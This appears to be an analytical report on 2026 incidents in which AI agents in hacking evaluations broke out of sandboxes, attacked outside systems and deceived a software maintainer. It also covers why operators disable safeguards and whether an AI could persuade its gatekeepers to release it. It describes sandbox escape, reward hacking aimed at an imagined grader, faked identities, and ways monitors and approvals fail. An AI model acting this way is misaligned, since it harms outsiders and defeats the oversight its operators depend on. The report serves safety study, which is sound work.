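Mythos 5 did not attack less when it saw signs that the internet was real, which suggests that it didn't attack only because it thought the internet was fake. When these signs were added just before the model committed to the package, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

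The model may not have been lying about its beliefs, since it may have mentioned a possibility that it considered remote. But possible harm to strangers had little effect on what it did. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it switched to saying that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

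Editing the output to state outright that the host was live on the public internet had more effect. In those replays, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so.

Another test suggests that the history of the run distorted the model's judgement. Anthropic showed each command result from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the rest of the run, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said the system was real in about 1% of its actions.

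The other two models responded to different things. Opus 4.7's mistake was mainly about permission. It already believed the company was real, and extra evidence of this made no difference. It acted against the company in 69% of unedited replays. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read and changed nothing. A firm instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

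In July, McKerchar and Anthropic both found it encouraging that the unreleased research model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop by itself. But when Anthropic replayed the moment at which it had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would still have had a 57% chance of being active after 100 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

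In resampling, the invented results may be unrealistic, and the model inherits a long record of its own earlier misconduct, which may encourage more. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a badly calibrated grader affects all conditions alike. The finding about Mythos 5 is such a comparison, so it is fairly strong evidence against the July explanation.

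### Rebuilding the situation from scratch

Replays cannot show how often a model would get into such a situation by itself. Anthropic therefore built new scenarios in which a second model, acting as an automated auditor, simulates the environment. The first is a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within its permitted scope. The second consists of ordinary software and data work that an agent cannot finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. The third is a simplified version of OpenAI's incident, with easy exploits so that it tests a model's willingness to use them rather than its skill.

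| Model | Hacking exercise: runs with a severely harmful action | Ordinary work: runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox | Hugging Face scenario: runs with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Severely harmful actions included faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious code and breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

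Anthropic warns against treating these figures as real-world rates. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users set an impossible task with unclear limits. Models that said they were in a simulation were also right. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 sometimes took the infrastructure to be real but the people it dealt with to be bots or actors.

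Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better in the hacking exercise than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the trend is less reassuring than the comparison with Mythos 5 alone. Anthropic has reservations, however, about using these tests to rank its models precisely. The improvement is clearer in ordinary work. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 performed worst in all its replications, but its figures for sandbox escape are higher for Sonnet 4.6. The tendency to push past a sandbox therefore did not begin with Mythos 5, and it isn't confined to hacking tests.

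### Impossible tasks and persistence

In each incident, the trigger was a task that the agent could not complete as intended. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. Those tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved.

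A task that nobody has solved is not necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators estimate that agents cannot exploit about 30–40% of the target programs through the intended flaw. That is more than the share nobody has solved, so either the estimate is too high or agents reached some correct answers without using that flaw.

OpenAI's models rarely gave up on a task, so when they hit these dead ends, they searched for a way around them. The company had also given some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. Agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board. This may be partly because longer runs gave them more time to find it, but the effect on containment is the same.

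The agents also kept going because they misunderstood how they would be marked. Within hours, they had found a general way to obtain correct answers without doing the tasks. They didn't simply submit those answers, because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check how they got each one. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have had full marks on the first day. Instead, they spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. The agents fit well with what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

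An acceptable way to give up can make a model much more likely to stop. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that started when it found its target gone, but within ten turns in only 40% of those that started later, when it was already investigating whether the internet was real. Together with the broken stop command that kept the early Opus 4.6 at its task, these results are some of the best evidence for blaming the environments, because a working way to stop would probably have prevented at least one of the attacks without any change to the model.

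### What training had rewarded

OpenAI traced some of the habits that the models brought to these tasks to their training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up that let it copy the original, and it received the reward for a correct solution. Another had to set the time on a post through an interface that didn't allow it. It gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the damage. In the same run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

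A rise in two habits during training does not show that one produced the other, or that either caused the attack. Anthropic tested the link more directly by training an Opus-class model on 80 of the company's own training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic reports that in simulations based on the summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack both internal and outside systems. It behaved worse than the same model before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. In the simplified Hugging Face scenario, the trained model attacked in 38% of runs, while the production models never attacked.

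*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes the same first step on a smaller scale. In that study, models trained in four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

Anthropic's experiment shows that rewarded cheating can be enough to produce such attacks in simulation, but not how much cheating is needed. The experiment used eighty flawed environments, whereas a normal training run mixes a smaller share of flawed tasks with many sound ones. Still, when Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April, it flagged over 10% of those in use for problems ranging from rewarded cheating to broken tasks. Anthropic does not consider cheating in training the only cause of its own incidents.

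Part of the explanation for Mythos 5 is that Anthropic left out a few early training environments that made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls the omission "a mistake stemming from imperfect information".

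A later experiment supports this judgement. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and added a broader set of such environments to its training. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Still, Anthropic found no single root cause for the bias, and milder forms of it did not increase during training. Models may learn to guess "simulation" when in doubt because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

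### What instructions can change

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. OpenAI compared the short, generic instructions it uses for research models with its production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request). It found that the production set-up could reduce the tendency by a factor of more than 100.

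This is a striking result for a change that leaves the model itself untouched, but it is preliminary. OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the comparison cannot show which one mattered. Its report also names the ChatGPT harness in one place and the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. OpenAI published no baseline for the "more than 100 times" figure, so readers cannot work out how often the behaviour still occurs. If it was common before, a hundredth of that rate can still matter when tens of thousands of agents run at once.

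Instructions also become less effective as a run continues. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. The real run lasted for more than 1,800 actions, so an instruction given at the beginning may have little effect by the end. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

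What testers tell a model also matters. If a model is told only that it has no internet access and then finds a connection, it can treat the false statement as a puzzle. An instruction not to access the internet would still apply, so Anthropic now asks outside testers to include one.

### How far the two explanations conflict

Much of the dispute is about emphasis. Either a sealed environment or a model that stopped would have prevented Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic eventually accepted both explanations, treating the configuration error as the "proximate cause" and the models' behaviour as a second failure that the error exposed. The distinction is also blurred because developers build the training environments in which models pick up their habits. A flawed training task and an unsealed test are both engineering mistakes, though the effects of the flawed training task stay with the model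 in every later task.

The explanations conflict over whether the models are excused because they believed they were in a simulation. For Mythos 5, the resampling results make the July answer untenable. The explanations also conflict over whether better sandboxes and ordinary security practice are enough. The attempts to leave a sandbox during routine software work suggest they are not, because customers run agents on such work in environments the developer does not control.

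Suppose that one run in 1,000 has a gap that the agent finds, and that the agent then does serious harm at the rate Anthropic measured in its hacking exercise. Over 100,000 runs, Mythos 5 would cause 82 harmful incidents and Opus 5 would cause 31. Closing nine gaps in ten would reduce Mythos 5's total to about eight. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that for hacking evaluations, a moderately better sandbox would prevent more harm than switching from Mythos 5 to Opus 5.

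The calculation also treats the sandbox and the model's restraint as independent layers, but an impossible task weakens both by giving the agent a reason to search for a gap and to use whatever it finds. This is a common-cause failure. Anthropic therefore asks testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. This is difficult for hacking tasks, because it is often unclear whether anyone can exploit a given flaw. Developers could drop the tasks that no model has solved, but those are also the most likely to reveal a jump in ability. An evaluation meant to find the limit of a model's ability will usually include some tasks the model cannot do, and the sandbox has to contain the model during those tasks without relying on its restraint.

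## Why do people switch safeguards off?

If a sandbox cannot rely on the model's restraint, it depends on the people who run it, and they often loosen it themselves. In the published accounts from 2026, nobody did so to cause harm. Operators turned safeguards off to test a model, granted broad access because it saved work, approved requests without reading them, dismissed alerts, or assumed that a partner had isolated the sandbox. Some of these choices were much more deliberate than others. A tester who switches off a classifier knows what has changed, but a company that trusts its supplier's sandbox may not realise it has made a decision.

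### Measuring a model without its safeguards

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all ran models without cyber classifiers in the evaluations that went wrong. UK AISI describes this as common practice. Evaluators have a good reason for it, since the classifiers would hide what the model can do.

But that reason doesn't explain every safeguard the testers left out. OpenAI's agents also ran without auto-review, a mode of its coding agent Codex in which a second model checks any action that needs extra permission. A reviewer that allowed attacks only on the assigned target might have left most of the measurement intact. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the Hugging Face incident. Auto-review might also have interrupted legitimate attacks, as Anthropic's misuse classifiers would have.

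OpenAI says that research work often runs without production safeguards. Where this is normal, nobody has to justify removing them for a particular test. UK AISI had similarly treated internet access as normal in its hacking evaluations, but now requires staff to justify it.

### Broad access for convenience

OpenAI's shared login for the package service took less work than a separate login for each run, but it let agents in different sandboxes exchange notes.

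Programmers make similar choices on their own computers. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command, but users can write rules that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% who allow an interpreter, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives.

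A broad permission rule prevents later interruptions as well as the current one, while a narrow rule has to be updated whenever the work changes. Sandboxes need similar upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Broad access also causes no error messages, so nothing prompts the user to narrow it later.

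Agents can also choose to switch safeguards off. When an Anthropic user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account, but a classifier blocked it.

### Approving requests without reading them

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. Anthropic says users pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

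The approval rate alone does not prove this. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, so they evidently do object to some things. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run, and recorded the tester's answer.

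The testers refused 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Approval fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. They refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared much about a test environment that held none of their own work. Programmers with their own work at risk might do better.

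The testers also caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is a small example of a common-cause failure, probably because the commands that looked harmless to the classifier also looked harmless to people.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different work.

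Anthropic published these results as it made auto mode the default, so it had a stake in them. It had been more cautious in an earlier post, reporting that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The later experiment suggests that few people review so carefully for long.

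Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. According to The Decoder's report on another Anthropic study, new users let Claude act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%.

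Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for less experienced users. They may have switched to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise work they can undo, but it doesn't help once a database has been deleted or a password leaked.

The danger of skipping permission requests depends heavily on the model. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios in which attackers used hostile text to try to take over a coding agent. With full access and no reviewer, 19% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and auto-review reduced this to 5.8%. Against Anthropic's newest models, an average of 0.09% succeeded with permission checks bypassed, and none succeeded in auto mode. OpenAI has since updated auto-review, so the 5.8% figure may be out of date.

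A sandbox reduces the number of approval requests without requiring users to trust the model more. Anthropic reported an 84% reduction, which would cut 100 requests in a session to 16. That is well below the 50 after which Anthropic's testers approved almost everything.

### Dismissing an alert

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less, or not at all, to a system that often gives false alarms. It is partly a sensible adaptation. If 99 alarms in 100 are false, a person who ignores each one will nearly always be right and can get on with other work sooner, but will also ignore the real alarm.

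Anthropic's review of its training environments had the conditions for alarm fatigue. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, and a person had to decide on each flag. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed flawed environments as false positives, which kept them in training longer.

Anthropic does not say why the reviewers got these cases wrong. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make flags more precise, so careless dismissals and imprecise flags may both have contributed.

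OpenAI's decision on June 27 is harder to explain by fatigue, because the staff on call had already worked out much of what the agents were doing when they advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI has not explained the reasoning of the people on call. It says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and it is now defining which behaviours staff must escalate and who can decide to pause work. The people on call may have had no rule that classed this as an emergency, and perhaps no clear authority to treat it as one.

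They may also have asked whether the evidence was strong enough to require a stop, when a weaker suspicion would have justified one. Suppose that *p* is the chance that an alert is serious, *H* is the harm if it is serious and nobody acts, and *C* is the cost of pausing. Pausing is worthwhile when

*pH* > *C*.

If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as the pause, a chance of harm above 0.1% is enough to justify pausing, so someone who is 99% sure that an alert is harmless should still pause.

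The consequences of stopping an evaluation and of continuing it fall on different people. Whoever stops it has to explain the idle computers and the delay to colleagues the same day. The harm from continuing may never happen, and in this case it fell on another company. OpenAI executives had reportedly told employees months earlier that tests had to move as fast as possible. No published evidence shows that this influenced the decision on June 27, but such pressure makes a pause seem worse than it is.

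### Assuming that a partner has closed the boundary

Anthropic believed Irregular's environments were sealed, but its models went online from them, and there was no alert for anyone to dismiss. Each company may have thought the other was responsible for checking.

That spring, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing most new features. The company later wrote that this effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Engineers securing their own systems can easily overlook a supplier's system.

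An unchecked assumption is also harder to find afterwards than other overrides. A bypassed permission check leaves a setting that an auditor can look up, and a dismissed alert usually leaves a log entry. If two companies each assume the other has checked the network, there may be no record of a decision.

### Guards on factory machines

Factories have long had the same problem. Many machines have a guard, such as a door that stops the machine when opened, and workers often disable it. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) investigated how often this happens and why in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, a study for the HVBG, which was then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers.

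The study used two questionnaires in metalworking. One asked for general opinions and drew 940 replies, about two-thirds from insurance inspectors and workplace safety specialists. For the other, inspectors on routine visits filled in a detailed form, usually with help from people at the plant, when they found a disabled guard or a worker showed them one. This produced 202 cases.

In the study's best-known result, the 940 respondents estimated that, on average, about 37% of guards were disabled, permanently or temporarily. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) presents this as something the study had shown, but nobody counted the guards. Safety specialists who worked in the plants estimated slightly less, just under a third.

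According to the HVBG report, disabling a guard took about 12 minutes on average in the 202 cases, and about three-quarters of them needed no special tool or other significant effort. The machines were not especially old. Operators most often said they gained faster work or a better view of what the machine was doing.

Some workers had little choice, because about 30–40% of the machines on which they had disabled a guard for automatic running or for setting up had no safe way to do the job with the guard working. Workers could have restored the guard quickly in 90% of cases, but when they had disabled it for one particular task, they left it disabled during automatic running 69% of the time.

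Managers often knew about the practice. The company tolerated it in almost 60% of cases and expected it of operators in about 14%. In 19 cases the manufacturer's technicians had shown people how to do it, and in ten the manufacturer had supplied the means. Claude Code and Codex are a close parallel in software, since both come with a mode that turns permission checks off.

Operators also rated the danger lower than inspectors and safety specialists did, averaging 2.53 against the experts' 4.23 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). The HVBG report attributes the gap to experience, arguing that "nothing has happened a thousand times" gradually becomes "nothing ever happens".

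There had been 27 accidents and 13 near misses on the 202 machines. According to the study, the disabled guards did not necessarily cause all of these, and there was no comparison group of machines with working guards. Inspectors would also have found visible tampering more easily than software changes, so the cases may not be typical.

A later survey supports the finding about managers. In Otto's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2022), about 850 safety specialists from all industries estimated that people tamper with more than a quarter of machines. Over half knew of at least one case that a superior had tolerated. Tampering and the resulting accidents were more common where managers tolerated it. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) cites the same survey's estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal.

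The correlation does not prove that tolerant managers cause tampering, because a badly designed guard could lead workers to disable it and managers to tolerate that. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) attributes most tampering to protection that does not suit the way people have to use the machine. This explanation also fits the programmers who write a broad rule because the sandbox or the permission checks get in the way.

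### The alarm on the Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded, killing eleven crew members. Three months later, the rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, told investigators that managers had set its general alarm to "inhibited" because they "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning" by false alarms (Reuters, *Key rig alarm disabled before blast*, 2010). PBS reports that the alarm had been set that way for a year.

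gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* quotes the Coast Guard's account, based on the technician's evidence, that certain inhibited gas detectors still reported to a control panel but did not sound the alarm. The crew could watch these readings on the bridge, and gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* argues that the automatic response was unnecessary with two people on watch there. On this view, the managers had replaced an automatic safeguard with a human one.

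Under that arrangement, someone has to notice the warning, understand it and raise the alarm, possibly within minutes and during an emergency. Williams testified that the alarm did not go off and that workers had to use the loudspeakers instead, according to Fox News.

The rig's owner, Transocean, disputed his account. It released statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms, and an inspection report from that April that found no inhibited gas detectors, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The inhibited alarm did not cause the blowout, and it is unclear whether a working one would have saved anyone.

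Williams said he had reported the setting to his supervisors, who told him the orders were to leave it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) also placed much of the blame above the crew, finding serious failures in how Transocean managed safety. As in many of the German factories, the people in charge had accepted the override.

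### When nothing goes wrong

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design was not supposed to allow. Each time, they studied the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle came back safely. They came to expect damage that they had once treated as a warning. Vaughan found that people had mostly followed the organisation's own rules, so looking for rule-breakers would have missed the problem.

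Safe outcomes are evidence of safety, but usually weaker evidence than they seem. If *n* independent runs pass without harm, the true rate of harm per run could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 safe runs, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 300 harmful runs in the next 100,000. The calculation also assumes that later runs are like the earlier ones, so much of the old evidence no longer applies to a more capable model.

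UK AISI's decision to allow internet access comes close to Vaughan's pattern. The models had changed, but the institute was still relying on a judgement it had made about earlier ones. It had broken none of its own rules, and the environment looked much as it always had.

OpenAI's case fits this explanation less well. Agents had been writing files to the package service since at least April 20, and staff saw them using its message board in late May and again in June but did not stop them. Staff seem to have become used to the warning sign, but different people may have seen it each time, and the leaders of the July response missed its significance. An organisation can also fail to act because one team doesn't learn what another has seen.

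Vaughan's idea does not explain Anthropic's open connection at all. People can only get used to a deviation they have noticed.

### Are people the weak link?

When people make mistakes that weaken containment, the system's design may be partly at fault. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and staff let a compromised evaluation continue. Robert Costello of the technology company Merlin Group told Axios that he would expect leading AI companies to design systems "that assume human error".

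But people also stopped some of the worst outcomes. In the UK AISI incident, a software maintainer refused the agent's malicious code, an outsider warned others about it, and the institute's staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. At Anthropic, employees noticed the records that an automated search had missed.

The people who succeeded were mostly better placed to do so. The maintainer had one proposed change to consider, knew the project, and could refuse without delaying their own work. A programmer facing the sixtieth request of the day has little time for each one, and refusing interrupts their own task. Human review seems to work much better when reviewers have few decisions to make and a reason to care about each one.

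These successes are also easier to find than failures, because a maintainer who accepts malicious code may never discover it, and UK AISI is still auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Vigilance may not be enough against a more capable agent, especially a more persuasive one.

Calling people the weak link also hides earlier decisions about what to ask of them. If a machine cannot be set up with its guard in place, the factory worker setting it up did not create that problem. The maintainer on GitHub did not agree to be the last safeguard in a government test.

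### When an override is right

Some overrides are necessary. Hugging Face's investigators had good reason to switch to an open-weight model when the safeguards on commercial models blocked their analysis of the attack. The work was urgent and the material stayed on machines they controlled.

Turning off classifiers for a capability evaluation can be justified in the same way, provided somebody has tested the remaining barriers and the agents cannot reach anyone who has not accepted the risk. UK AISI's evaluation failed the second condition from the start. OpenAI's may have seemed to meet both conditions when it began, but not after the alert on June 27. Continuing without classifiers after that required a new decision, whatever had justified it before.

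The override also has to be as narrow as its purpose. On an oil rig, it makes sense to stop a smoke detector in the welding shop from waking everyone, as long as someone is watching the panel. That does not justify silencing detectors elsewhere or leaving the setting in place when nobody is welding. Some of the German machine operators similarly asked for an extra operating mode for the work they had been disabling the guard to do.

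## Could an AI system persuade the people guarding it to let it out?

The operators who loosened safeguards in 2026 had their own reasons, such as saving time. An AI system that can talk to its operators might give them another. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model can talk a trained operator into breaking a containment rule. The evidence comes from role-playing games, experiments on ordinary people making smaller decisions, and one real attempt to influence a software maintainer, which failed. It suggests that some people would give in some of the time, so the risk depends heavily on how much one person can do alone.

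### The gatekeeper argument

A sealed system is only useful if somebody reads its output. If that reader also has the authority to open the sandbox, the system can try to persuade them to let it out instead of breaking out, and a stronger sandbox doesn't prevent this.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about 114 years to think for every hour that passed for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

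In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that even a perfectly isolated oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, affects the world through its answers. It might convince its controllers to give it more control, or it might never mention release but give answers that eventually lead to it. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) adds that people may become dependent on the oracle. Armstrong still considers oracles strictly safer than AI systems that act freely, partly because people can add many further precautions.

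### The AI box tests

Some people said they could always refuse to let an AI out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, invited them to test this in a role-playing game. He played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and they talked by text for at least two hours. He offered the gatekeeper $10 for holding out in the first game, in March, and $20 in the second, in July, but both gatekeepers let him out.

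Yudkowsky then wrote a protocol for future games. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can reject any argument for any reason or none. The AI's player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to release the AI. Other rules favour the AI. The gatekeeper has sole power over the decision and cannot consult anyone, and the AI's player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs on the AI. Both players promise to reveal only the outcome unless they agree otherwise.

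Later results were mixed. In a 2008 essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had played three more games for larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. Another player, Tuxedage, reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a player's account of giving in.

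Yudkowsky won three of five games, but five games are too few to estimate reliably how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, the result would fit any true rate from about 15% to 95%. They were not, because Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who favoured boxing and said they could not imagine changing their minds. That makes his wins more surprising, although people who volunteer for such a game may be unusually willing to change their minds in response to an argument.

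Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret so that sceptics could not read them and decide that they would have resisted. This is a reasonable concern, but secrecy also prevents anyone from checking why the gatekeepers gave in. The gatekeepers knew that giving in was harmless, and some may have wanted to draw attention to a risk they took seriously. Players have released transcripts of several other games, but gatekeepers who win seem more willing to publish, so these transcripts are not a fair sample.

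Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". If the gatekeepers took the game seriously, the results show that some people who are certain they would refuse to let an AI out are wrong. The experiments did not test how an operator would behave with a real system, a colleague to ask and the option of ending the conversation. Yudkowsky suggested versions with several gatekeepers but left them for others to run.

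### What experiments have measured

On average, language models have been about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared the two directly and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the results varied widely between studies, so models may do much better in some situations.

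*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,242 people in which an AI model misled people more often than human persuaders did. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards an answer that was sometimes wrong. The persuader was either a person, who earned money for succeeding, or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the persuader's answer was wrong, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a person. Quiz takers would have got some of these two-option questions wrong without any persuasion, so the ten-point gap is more informative than either rate. Claude's influence declined over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. This is mildly reassuring for operators who work with the same system every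 day, although much more capable models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

An operator cannot count on true claims being more persuasive than false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Participants whose model promoted the conspiracy also reported more trust in AI than those whose model debunked it.

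*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked with a model for about seven minutes. People the model tried to persuade were more likely to sign a real petition than people who had a neutral conversation, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the model that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so studies that measure only opinions are a poor guide to what people will do.

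The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An operator who already finds a safeguard annoying may be in a similar position. The system would only have to prompt this operator to do something they were already inclined to do.

An AI system also needs an opportunity to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in everyday life. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point in a yes-or-no vote on the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points.

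Only 60% of the covert group had a conversation where the subject came up. If the whole effect came from them, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations per person, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The AI box rules require the gatekeeper to stay for two hours of open argument, the condition in which persuasion works best, but a real operator can leave. However, an agent working on an operator's project would have many more natural chances to bring up its own permissions than a chatbot has to bring up basic income.

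*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to containment. Its 120 participants made four simulated decisions, one of which was how much access to their files to give a coding agent. In one group, participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal, and they made the decision that served it 65.4% of the time. Some would probably have made the same choice without any pressure, so this figure doesn't measure persuasion alone. The rate was 30.4% in another group, where a second model read the conversation and privately advised the participant. For the decision about file access, the rate was 39 points lower with the second model's advice.

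### From a survey to a broken rule

The participants in these experiments had no rule to break. Signing a petition takes a minute and doesn't put anyone's job at risk, and a participant who gives a simulated agent too much access loses nothing. An operator knows that the system should stay contained, may have had training, and may have to explain the decision to colleagues. These differences probably make an operator much less likely to give in than the figures above suggest, but nobody has measured the difference.

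Other differences favour the system. It may talk with many operators over months, whereas participants in most of these experiments had one short conversation with a system they did not depend on. The system may also need to succeed only once. If ten people can each open a sandbox alone, and each has an independent 1% chance of ever giving in, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%.

### The maintainer who refused

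In July 2026, during the evaluation at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer had the power to refuse. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and the institute thinks the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. It says it had never before seen deception appear this clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

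The agent already had internet access, so it wasn't asking for its own release. But the maintainer was still a gatekeeper, with the authority to let something through and good reason not to. The maintainer's refusal is encouraging but very limited evidence, since a safeguard that worked 95% of the time would still fail once in every 20 attempts.

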